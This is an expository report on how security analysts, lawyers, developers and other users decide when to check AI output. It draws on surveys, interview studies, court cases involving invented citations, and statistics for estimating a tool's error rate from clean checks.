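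Practitioners disagree about whether checking AI output takes up the time it saves. A Reddit user in Nath and colleagues' sample estimated that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its AI system as dealing with incidents. Another had to verify and fix AI-written search patterns for a firewall and wasn't sure of having saved any time. A respondent in Kholoosi and colleagues' study tested an AI-reported vulnerability by hand for five hours before concluding that it was a non-issue. But a senior analyst on Reddit said that a language model had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to less than two. That team still reviews the model's analysis before acting, so if the figures are right, the review must be very short.

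### Choosing work that is easy to check

Analysts can also limit their exposure to errors by choosing what to ask for. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in about 4% of the queries that Singh and colleagues read. Among the 950 queries about commands, the share was 3%, and all of those requests for a verdict came from seven analysts. Analysts usually asked what a command does. The researchers infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to reach the verdict themselves.

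Analysts may also have asked for explanations partly because GPT-4 could do little else in this trial. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Given a single command, it could explain the command but had no way to determine whether an administrator ran it routinely. Most of the analysts were light users, and one person sent about 600 of the queries.

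A wrong explanation can mislead an analyst as badly as a wrong verdict. If the model says that a command lists files when it also deletes a log, the analyst may believe the command is harmless and close the alert. Analysts tend to ask about commands they don't recognise, so it is hard for them to notice such a mistake from the answer alone. The query logs don't show whether anyone then looked up the command's documentation, but they suggest that analysts noticed some failures. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors.

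The Reddit posts show a similar preference for modest tasks. Triage and incident response came up in 43% of the posts about possible uses but 18% of the posts about uses already adopted, where scripts and search queries (28%) and reports (26%) were more common. Nath and colleagues suggest that analysts adopt AI first where they keep control and can easily verify the result. An analyst can run an AI-written query on old data to see whether it finds a known attack, but no quick test shows that an alert is harmless.

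Choosing tasks this way requires no estimate of the error rate, which may be why it is popular. It is a less reliable guide to how much harm an error would do, because a script can be easy to test and still do great damage. An engineer told Thurner and colleagues that analysts must understand an AI-written script before running it on a customer's systems.

The clearest example of matching checks to the harm an error could do comes from one Reddit post. The poster's team lets a language model assess alerts that are numerous and have little impact, and a human looks only at the outliers. Five posts on the same forums described systems that handle whole classes of routine alerts on their own, and a self-described security chief had one that cuts computers off from the network and disables suspicious accounts. Nobody verified these claims or the posters' jobs, and people who discuss AI on Reddit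 are probably keener on new technology than most of their colleagues.

Some of the people surveyed by Kholoosi and colleagues also rank AI-reported flaws by risk, based on severity and the importance of the affected system. They use the ranking to decide which flaws to fix first. If they verified flaws in the same order, they would also be matching their checking to the cost of error, but the researchers didn't ask how long they spent verifying each flaw.

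### Decisions that practitioners would leave to AI

The SANS survey asked respondents which AI-generated security decisions they were confident in without human interaction. They could tick as many as they liked:

| Decision | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritising vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Triaging and prioritising alerts | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
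| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

Fewer than half of the respondents chose any one task, although only 7% ticked "none applicable". Bromiley argues that this order follows the tools' abilities, with structured tasks near the top and novel judgments near the bottom. The cost of error explains the order less well. An AI that responds to an incident may shut down the wrong server, yet more respondents would let it handle incidents than would let it confirm that a threat is real. But the categories overlap. Confirming a threat is part of triaging alerts, and the two got different scores, so the wording may have affected the answers. Only 10% of the respondents were SOC analysts, and most of the others probably do not triage alerts for a living.

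Confidence also differs from practice. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 7% described the deployment as fully autonomous. In the survey by Kholoosi and colleagues, 80% of AI users treated the output as a recommendation that needs human review, 14% said it only supplemented their existing methods, and 6% let AI make decisions with minimal oversight. Most of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues likewise wanted AI to assist analysts, not replace them. People in all three groups could still approve an output after a glance and consider that a review.

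### Too many alerts or too few

Most of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to err on the side of false positives. One said that when a model takes part in a security decision, "it's better to overreact", and another would leave the final verification to humans. The escalation threshold supports these views as long as a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm.

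Other practitioners want the opposite. In the SANS survey, 43% asked for AI that reduces false positives, and Bromiley lists false positives and alert fatigue among the tools' main shortcomings. Nath and colleagues found 18 posts praising language models for sorting alerts and removing false alarms. A better tool could satisfy both groups, but with any given tool, a team that escalates more of the doubtful alerts will catch more attacks and waste more of its analysts' time. Escalating doubtful alerts makes sense for a few critical servers. Doing so across tens of thousands of alerts a day would bring back the false alarms that SOCs bought these tools to stop.

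One analyst disagreed with the others and thought acting too late was more dangerous than acting on a mistaken verdict. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", the analyst said, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst called automated responses too risky. A manager said they could, for example, block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server.

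Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different actions. Locking one employee's account or disconnecting a suspect laptop does little harm, so the investigation can come afterwards. Isolating a critical server may stop the business, so the check should come first unless the evidence of an attack is already strong. The analyst who would lock the account before investigating is still matching the check to the harm an error would do, but is also considering the harm of waiting.

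### Why analysts skip checks

The interviewers asked practitioners to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. Almost everyone gave over-reliance the highest rating, above hallucinations, mainly because it could let an attack through. A few admitted that they don't always verify the output. From the interviews, Thurner and colleagues drew up a list of seven human factors that contribute to over-reliance. Each affects one of the four numbers in the checking rule, or the analyst's estimate of it:

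- **The cost of a check.** Time pressure makes every minute of checking more expensive, and burnout and fatigue make careful evaluation harder.
- **The catch rate.** Analysts who lack expertise trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do, and are less likely to see what is wrong with them. Familiarisation, meaning constant use of the tool, wears down the ability to check independently.
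- **The apparent chance of an error.** A model can present a wrong answer in a coherent and logical way, which the researchers call presentation bias. Through normalisation, growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance.
- **The cost of an error to the analyst.** An analyst who shares a decision with an AI feels less personally responsible for it. The researchers call this identification.

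An analyst who skips a check on a minor alert because the queue is long may be making the right choice. Normalisation, where skipping checks becomes a habit, is more dangerous because the tool has not become any more accurate. One manager predicted that people would use a model every day, see it work, and at some point skip the review because that is easier. They would then skip it again, until the model made more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". The manager was warning about other people's behaviour, and experiments on declining vigilance are a better test of the prediction than interviews. The habit could persist because when an analyst closes an alert unchecked and nothing happens, the tool seems to have been right, even though a missed attack looks the same until somebody discovers it.

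Some interviewees thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others believed that models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who gain most from the tool are the least able to check it. One analyst feared that the problem would grow as new staff came to depend on AI, and asked how many people can still read a conventional map. A SANS survey respondent's team partly addresses this by treating its AI as "a digital intern", checking its work and continuing to practise the underlying tasks so that people can take over when it fails.

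### How teams check the tool itself

Analysts check individual outputs to decide whether to act on them, but a team also needs to know how often its tool is wrong. The SANS survey asked about this in several ways, including how many times in the past year an AI security tool had led the respondent's team in the wrong direction. Of the respondents, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten, 13% said 11 to 20, and 9% said more than 20. The rest were unsure or didn't use AI.

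These figures describe teams, so they don't show that two-thirds of practitioners had followed bad advice themselves. They also don't account for how many alerts each tool handled. Ten misleading answers would be far worse from a tool that handled 50 alerts than from one that handled 50,000. Most importantly, respondents could count only the errors that somebody had noticed, so a team that never reopens a "harmless" verdict could honestly answer "never" even if some of those verdicts were wrong.

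The same problem affects the trend. The share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. The tools may have got worse, or practitioners may have found more faults because they used AI more, as active use also grew from 50% to 78%. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted alongside the results, favours the second explanation. SANS sells training, and Bromiley concludes that a shortage of people with AI skills underlies every operational problem in the survey, but he doesn't support this by comparing trained and untrained teams.

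Respondents described four ways of validating their tools: periodic reviews (52%), post-mortems after incidents (49%), running the AI in parallel with traditional systems (41%) and comparison with industry benchmarks (29%). A post-mortem starts from a known incident, so it can't reveal an attack that is still hidden. Periodic reviews may find hidden attacks, but only if the reviewers open alerts that the tool dismissed. Bromiley considers parallel running the most rigorous of the four because it compares the tool with another system continuously. Parallel running can reveal attacks that the older system catches and the AI dismisses, but not those that both miss.

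The choice of success measures matters as much as the method of validation. The most common measure was time and cost saved, which 45% of respondents track. The reduction in false-positive alerts followed at 41%, and 37% track precision, the share of the tool's alarms that are real attacks. Only 25% track recall, the share of real attacks that the tool catches. The other three-quarters reported no measure of missed attacks, the error that Thurner and colleagues' interviewees feared most. A team that tracked only hours saved and false alarms removed might have judged GPT-4.1 a success in the test by Tsegai and colleagues, even though it dismissed about four in ten attack alerts.

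Recall is hard to measure because the team has to find attacks that its tool missed. One way to find them is to fully investigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If one dismissed alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. At 30 minutes per investigation, that sample would take an analyst more than six working days.

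## How do other users decide what to check?

Outside security, too, most people say they check AI output at least some of the time. Ryser and colleagues asked 187 users of language models about this between December 2024 and January 2025. 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said it depends on the situation, and 11% said they never do. A quarter described basing the decision on the possible consequences of an error. One of them liked to verify an answer needed for a university essay, while others didn't check answers about general knowledge.

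One respondent said they were more likely to check an answer if a mistake would do more harm, if they knew too little to judge the answer, or if it seemed illogical. In the expected-loss rule, the harm corresponds to the loss, and seeming illogical corresponds to the chance of an error. Knowledge matters because people who know little about a subject rarely spot a mistake just by reading the answer, so looking it up helps them more.

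These are self-reports, and some are inconsistent. Some participants said they always verify AI output but also admitted relying uncritically on AI-written summaries, perhaps because they didn't think of a summary as something that could be false. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. That figure can be consistent with the 11% who never check, because people who check selectively also accept some answers unchecked. Together, the two groups made up 62% of the sample.

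For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans in May 2025. They asked in an open question whether people check AI results, and 890 respondents gave usable answers. Of those, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

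Many people checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes or had caught some themselves. Others did so when the topic was important, when their employer required it, or when a mistake would embarrass them in front of colleagues or clients. Those who didn't check gave three main reasons:

- **They used AI for nothing important.** By the expected-loss rule, this is a good reason.
- **They trusted it.** Some believed that a tool with access to the whole internet must be right, which is a misunderstanding. Others had checked at first and stopped because the answers were usually good, which is reasonable if their early checks were a fair test.
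- **Checking would defeat the purpose of a tool meant to save time.** This holds only where an error would cost less than the check.

Some respondents wanted to know how often AI is wrong and which kinds of answer are more reliable.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). According to *Who Thinks First?* (2026), workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They also described spending less of their effort on gathering information and more on verifying it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that workers in the same survey who were confident in their own abilities kept up their scrutiny. The link between confidence in AI and lower effort could reflect over-reliance, or it could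 reflect good judgment if people were most confident on tasks that the tool does well. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations without measuring whether the answers were right.

### Delegating only what one can check

Like the security analysts who asked for explanations instead of verdicts, other users limit the risk in advance by giving the tool only work they can judge. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed thirteen interns and junior software developers in Brazil. Whether these developers used AI depended most often on whether they could check the result, rather than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. Another, who had never learned to configure cloud servers, wouldn't blindly trust AI to do it.

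The developers used AI for tasks with a known right answer or a standard pattern, such as page layouts, simple database operations and automated tests. They themselves handled decisions about a program's overall structure and its business rules, which specify how the software must behave for a particular company. Whether a business rule is correct depends on facts about the client that the model may not have.

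Two of them described using AI for work they couldn't judge. One let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client spotted a mistake in it, and the developer's team had to reverse operations. The other used AI to build Google Maps into a product without knowing how the integration worked, asked a colleague to review it, and still felt uneasy.

The developers may follow their rule less strictly than they say. For example, they use AI to work with outside code libraries that they don't think are worth studying, and most said AI lets them do things they haven't mastered, such as finishing tasks in unfamiliar programming languages. Nearly all thought AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that this applied to them.

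Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, found similar habits among its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They preferred to delegate tasks that were self-contained, boring or easy to verify, or where code quality didn't matter much, such as throwaway research code. One engineer found Claude amazing for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

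This engineer is deciding whether to use the tool at all, not how much to check its output. If checking a result takes nearly as long as producing it by hand, the tool saves little time even when the result is right. Some staff spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, usually because they had to debug its code or work out what it did.

Some of the engineers used Claude only within their own field, where they could verify the output, while others used it for what they didn't know, as long as the task seemed simple. The second approach depends on recognising which tasks are simple in an unfamiliar field, which can be hard. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

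Anthropic sells Claude, and its engineers are not typical users. They also said that the limits of what they delegate keep changing, and the models they used in 2025 are now several generations old. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People still mostly decided what to do, while Claude mostly decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, and their sessions succeeded more often. This fits the advice to delegate what one understands, but the researchers judged success by evidence such as passing tests, which can miss errors.

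### Checking before work reaches a client

Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. These workers used AI largely for first drafts and concentrated their checking just before a draft went to a client. The researchers call this *release work*.

A sales and marketing lead followed the links ChatGPT gave as sources and kept getting "page not found" errors. The answer seemed right, but the lead still had to find real sources to defend it. At a law firm, a partner told the team to treat AI as a starting point and go back to the statutes. The firm's librarian also checked with the official gazette and the government printers to see whether Parliament had changed the law. A development lead at a printing company would let AI analyse the finances but never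 make financial decisions.

Waiting until release to check output makes sense because many drafts are abandoned, and errors in those do almost no harm. But a check at the end is often short of time because of a deadline. It also misses errors that cause harm inside the company, such as a wrong market estimate that leads an owner to order too much stock.

A final check also works only if the person doing it knows the subject. One business partner used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field where they had no deep experience, and believed they had contributed far more than many experienced people could. A trainer in the power industry warned against using AI outside your own field, because there "you cannot review it, you cannot check". The interviews can't show whether the proposal was good.

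People who have run into errors say they check more. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in the same two countries. Of those who had problems with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verify outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, among 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations also said they checked more often. Bad experiences may have made these people more careful, or they may have found more errors because they were already careful.

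### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers fail to check AI output, even though legal work ought to be where people check most. A court can punish a lawyer for a false filing, the client may lose the case, and anyone can look up whether a cited decision exists. In 2023 a judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and many others have since made the same mistake.

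Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects court decisions about legal filings that contain AI hallucinations. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

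The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. His database can't be used to measure how common the problem is, because it includes only filings that led to a decision about AI-invented material, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI.

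Courts may catch a larger share of invented citations than other institutions, since the opposing side has a reason to look them up. Readers of scientific papers are less adversarial. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Journals and the sites that host unpublished papers stopped only a fraction of them.

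Under the expected-loss rule, a lawyer should nearly always look up a citation from an AI. Suppose the lookup takes $5 worth of the lawyer's time and filing an invented case leads to a $2,500 penalty. The lookup then pays for itself if more than one citation in 500 is invented, even without counting the harm to the client or the lawyer's reputation.

Many of the lawyers in the early cases seem to have misjudged how likely an error was, rather than how serious it would be. Someone who sees no chance of an error has no reason to check, however high the stakes. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), these lawyers told courts that they hadn't known AI could fabricate information, or that they had thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw.

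People without legal training may check even less. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users' accounts of acting on legal advice from AI, and most of the accounts didn't mention checking it. Some users may have checked without saying so. But if the accounts are roughly accurate, high stakes alone don't make people check. One reason may be that people who turn to AI because they have no lawyer also have nobody to ask whether the advice is right.

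### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. Because they owe the court honesty and accuracy, the more work they give to AI, the more they have to verify by hand. Abogacía Española (2025), the website of the Spanish bar, puts the idea as a formula:

Net value of using AI = efficiency − verification cost

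Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes the burden of checking as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work, so the argument applies mainly to the work that lawyers charge most for.

A critic replied in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers already verify everything, including memos by junior colleagues, so AI creates no new duty. The critic added that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from scratch, even with the checking. A practising lawyer objected in the comments that invented cases are a new burden, because someone can search for a long time before concluding that a case doesn't exist. Free lookup tools have since greatly shortened that search, but someone still has to read the cases that do exist.

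Who is right depends largely on whether the lawyer would have done this reading anyway. Suppose a brief relies on ten cases, and a lawyer working by hand needs two hours to find them, three to read them and three to write. With an AI draft, the lawyer spends three hours reading the cited cases and one hour editing, which cuts the work from eight hours to four. A second lawyer already knows ten suitable cases and needs only the three hours of writing. If the AI draft cites ten different cases, this lawyer also spends four hours reading and editing, an hour more than writing the brief by hand.

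These numbers are invented, and neither Yuvaraj nor the critic measured how long lawyers take. Kramer and colleagues measured a small time saving among security analysts, but it could have been due to chance. Even a lawyer who reads every cited case won't learn which important case the AI left out, so a full check may also require doing some of the original research.

The critic also called it negligent to do legal research with a general-purpose chatbot instead of a specialist tool. Specialist tools search real legal sources before answering, but they still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Current versions may do better.

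A lawyer who knew where a tool fails could check less without taking more risk. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 permits less verification when earlier testing gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the results. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers who can't run such tests have to verify everything or accept significant risk. Most of them have no figures on how often their tool misquotes a case or overstates what the case decided.

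### Errors that look right

Many users check an answer only when it seems wrong. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they know. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents described this as following a "gut instinct". This approach takes almost no effort and catches some errors, but Kelley and colleagues warn that people who rely on it may not check an answer whose only errors are hard to spot.

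Checking only the answers that look odd also makes a tool seem more accurate than it is. Suppose 10 of a tool's 100 answers are wrong, and 7 of those look odd. The user finds those 7 errors and accepts the other 3. A new version gets only 4 of 100 answers wrong, and 1 of those looks odd. The user now finds 1 error instead of 7 and may conclude that the tool is seven times as reliable, but still accepts 3 wrong answers.

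Something similar may be happening in law as invented cases become rarer. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions courts had set aside. The cases were real, and the errors could pass for ordinary legal writing. A lookup tool can expose an invented case, but finding that a real case doesn't support the argument takes careful reading, and only a lawyer who knows the client can recognise a needless concession.

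In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer failed to correct such errors even after the other side had pointed them out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

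Relying on suspicion to decide what to check works better for people who know the subject. In Dorf on Law's *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (2026), a law professor describes getting a confident answer from Claude that contradicted what the professor had told students about states' immunity from lawsuits. When the professor challenged it, Claude said it couldn't name a Supreme Court case that clearly supported its answer. Three other AI tools gave the professor's answer and cited the right authority. The professor then confirmed it by reading the cases. A student with no prior view would have had no reason to challenge Claude's first answer.

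Even experts have no reason to suspect an error that fits what they already believe, so when a mistake would be serious, they also need to check answers that seem right. For less important work, a lawyer could read the cases behind one or two randomly chosen citations in each memo. Over time, this would also give a rough idea of how often the tool misstates cases.

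## How do users learn where an AI tool fails?

Users learn an AI tool's weaknesses from the outputs they check, from errors that surprise them, from other people's reports, and from running the tool alongside an existing method. A lawyer who reads the cases behind a few randomly chosen citations is starting to learn these weaknesses, and so is an analyst who remembers that a tool once mistook the nightly backups for data theft.

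Users can estimate a tool's error rate from the outputs they check, because these include successes as well as errors. An analyst who checks the evidence behind 200 "harmless" verdicts and finds four wrong can estimate that about one in fifty such verdicts is wrong. If all four involved logins from abroad, the tool may be more likely to fail on those.

Users can learn more from a surprising error than from many correct answers if they find its cause. The model flagged the backups because it didn't have the company's schedule. An analyst who works this out, instead of just noting that the tool gets backups wrong, can predict similar false alarms when the finance team exports its accounts at the end of the quarter.

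Other people's reports cover cases that one user would never meet. In November 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model would not be appreciably better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that readers should save it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Such advice can save a user weeks of trial and error. But people tend to report striking successes and failures without saying how many times they tried, so their reports are more useful for learning what can go wrong than how often it does.

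Parallel running can give a rough estimate of how many attacks the tool and the older system both miss, though it can't identify them. Suppose that in one month the AI catches 80 real attacks and the older system catches 50, including 40 that the AI also caught. The AI therefore caught 80% of the attacks that the older system found. If it also caught 80% of all attacks, there were about 100 in total. The two systems found 90 between them, so both missed about 10. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both systems tend to miss the same attacks. The 10 attacks that only the older system caught are the most useful cases for the failure profile, since each is a confirmed miss by the AI.

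### Which errors can people learn to predict?

Some errors are much easier to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a 2019 paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, with a game in which participants inspected objects on an assembly line with help from a simulated AI. Participants could accept the AI's verdict, which earned them four cents if it was right and lost them sixteen if it was wrong, or take a safe option that paid nothing. Accepting makes money on average only when the AI is more than 80% likely to be right, so participants gained by learning which objects it misjudged.

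The researchers varied what they called the error boundary, the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Participants did better when they could describe the boundary with few features, such as "it fails on small blue objects", and when the AI failed every time the description applied. An AI with a simple, consistent error boundary can therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one whose errors look random.

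GPT-4.1 tends to dismiss alerts after an empty search. This pattern comes close to this ideal, because an analyst can see that the search was empty before deciding whether to trust the verdict. A tool that fails whenever an attacker uses an unfamiliar technique also has a simple error boundary, but the analyst can't use it, because recognising the technique is the hard part of the job.

With a simulated AI that judges coloured shapes, users can hope to see every kind of case. But a language model can answer questions on almost anything, so users have to guess how it will do on new questions from the few they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in a 2024 paper, *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* They showed people whether a language model had answered one question correctly and asked how this changed their expectations about another. They used about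 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks to build a statistical model of how people generalise, then compared its predictions with what language models got right.

When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. In an invented example, a weak model gives people little reason to trust it, so they give it only 10 easy questions, and it gets them all right. A stronger model answers some hard questions well, so people trust it with 50, and it gets 46 right. If a correct answer gains one point and an error loses one, the stronger model scores 42 and the weak one 10. If an error loses 20 points, the stronger model scores −34 and the weak one still scores 10. The stronger model knows more, but it is right on only 92% of the questions people trust it with, and with the larger penalty it would need to be right on more than 95% to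 score above zero.

Both papers are dated, since Bansal and colleagues used a simulated AI and the strongest language model in the later paper was GPT-4. A second 2024 paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* by Zhou and colleagues, supports the concern about generalising. Models made fewer errors on questions that people find easier, but they made some errors at every level of difficulty. The larger and more heavily trained models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often.

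Miller (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, argues that experience with people misleads users about where a language model will fail. A person who is bad at something tends to have consistent blind spots, while a language model may contradict itself or invent a name in otherwise competent work. Miller thinks the most direct remedy is exposure to the model's characteristic failures. That is plausible, but Miller tested how to make a model's language less human, not whether users learn from its failures.

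### What does a run of clean checks show?

A user who has checked many outputs without finding an error still can't conclude that the tool never fails. If each output has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the error rate for which this chance is 5%. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Each extra zero in the claim takes ten times as many checks:

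| Checks without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

One error in n checks raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. A user who finds one error in 300 checks can therefore claim only that the rate is below about 1.6%, and would need roughly 170 more checks without an error to bring the bound below 1%.

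The rule assumes that a check never misses an error. If checks catch only a fraction d of errors, the bound after n clean checks is 3/(nd), so 300 clean quick checks that catch half of all errors support a bound of only 2%. The bound also applies only to the mix of cases that the user checked. If an analyst has 300 clean checks spread evenly over ten kinds of alert, each kind has only 30 checks, and the error rate for any one kind could still be about 10%.

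Users learn about common failures quickly. If a tool gets a fifth of some task wrong, a user who checks 14 outputs has a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one error. But when failures are rare and serious, one person's experience isn't enough to decide how much checking they warrant. In the earlier worked example, the full check on an alert from a critical server was worthwhile if the verdict had more than about a 0.03% chance of being wrong. To show that the risk was lower than that, an analyst would need to do about 10,000 checks in a row without finding an error, which would take almost a century at two such alerts a week.

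A hundred teams could do it in about a year by pooling their results, provided they used the same model in the same way on similar alerts. A vendor is better placed to collect such figures than any of its customers, but has more reason to present them favourably. Until someone has the figures, the analyst should keep doing the full check, however well the tool has done so far.

### Why don't unchecked outputs reveal their errors?

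The rule of three also assumes that the user checks a fair sample. In practice, whether anyone discovers an error often depends on the tool's output. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 alerts. It passes 100 to an analyst, including 60 false alarms, and marks the other 900 as harmless, including nine attacks. The analyst investigates all 100 alerts passed on and a random 45 of those marked harmless. The analyst will see all 60 false alarms but has about a 63% chance of seeing none of the nine missed attacks.

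That analyst would reasonably conclude that the tool is too sensitive and might ask for a setting that raises fewer alarms, even though the tool would then probably miss more attacks. The analyst has an accurate picture of the errors that cause extra work but knows almost nothing about those that let intruders in.

Some of the missed attacks will eventually be discovered, but they may be hard to learn from. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), a trade commentary, points out that such a miss surfaces later, when nobody can trace it to a decision. If investigators find in March that an intruder entered in October, they may be unable to tell whether the AI dismissed an alert, an analyst closed one, or no rule triggered one. By then the company may also be using a different model.

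Trust can reinforce itself through biased feedback, because a user who trusts a tool checks less, finds fewer errors and so trusts it more. Distrust can last for a similar reason. The analyst in Singh and colleagues' study who stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row could not find out whether those two were typical. Denrell and March described this in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. To correct their view of the tool, a distrustful user needs to try it again, whereas a trusting user, who already uses it every day, needs to check outputs that seem fine.

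Random checks correct the bias towards errors that are easy to see, because the user knows what share of the outputs they cover. If the analyst opens one in 20 dismissed alerts at random and finds two attacks over several months, the best estimate is that the tool dismissed about 40 attacks. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because two is a small number.

Users may learn nothing about an AI tool's failures even from cases they have reviewed. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was badly wrong, their decisions became far worse, even though they could see data that didn't support its prediction. A nurse who accepts a wrong prediction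 counts it as another success unless someone later reports what happened to the patient.

### How well do people estimate a tool's reliability?

Experiments can remove this bias by telling participants after every case whether the tool was right. People's estimates still go wrong, partly because they give recent errors too much weight. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), participants drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision alarm. The alarm made errors throughout the session for some participants, and only in the first or second half for others. Participants who had seen errors more recently thought the alarm was less reliable and trusted it less.

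Participants also relied on the alarm differently depending on whether it gave false alarms or missed obstacles, and on whether it was sounding at the time. This makes sense, because false alarms give people reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds, and misses give them reason to doubt it when it is silent. Older adults also adjusted to the alarm's characteristics, but took longer. People who had operated farm vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarm's warnings than people who had not.

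Hutchinson and colleagues tracked such estimates case by case in experiments published in 2022. Students classified ships with advice from an automated aid, saw the correct answer each time, and then estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. The aid's reliability sometimes changed without warning, in one experiment between 95% and 55%. On average, the estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the change and never fully caught up. They depended heavily on whether the aid's latest answer had been right.

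In a simple learning rule from psychology, the user moves their estimate of the tool's reliability a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result, counting a correct answer as 100% and an error as 0%. If the fraction is 5%, one error lowers an estimate of 100% to 95%, and 45 correct answers in a row bring it back up to 99.5%. If a tool fails once in 1,000 cases, someone who learns this way would be too suspicious of it just after an error and would then treat it as almost perfect for hundreds of cases. Because they forget old results quickly, they would also notice a large drop in reliability sooner than someone who gave every past case equal weight.

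*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how seeing more of a system, and how noticeable its errors are, affect two skills, sensitivity and calibration. Users are sensitive if they give higher reliability estimates to more reliable systems, and calibrated if their estimates are close to the true figures. Someone who rates a 90% reliable tool at 70% and an 80% reliable one at 60% is sensitive but poorly calibrated, so they would choose the more reliable tool but check its output too much.

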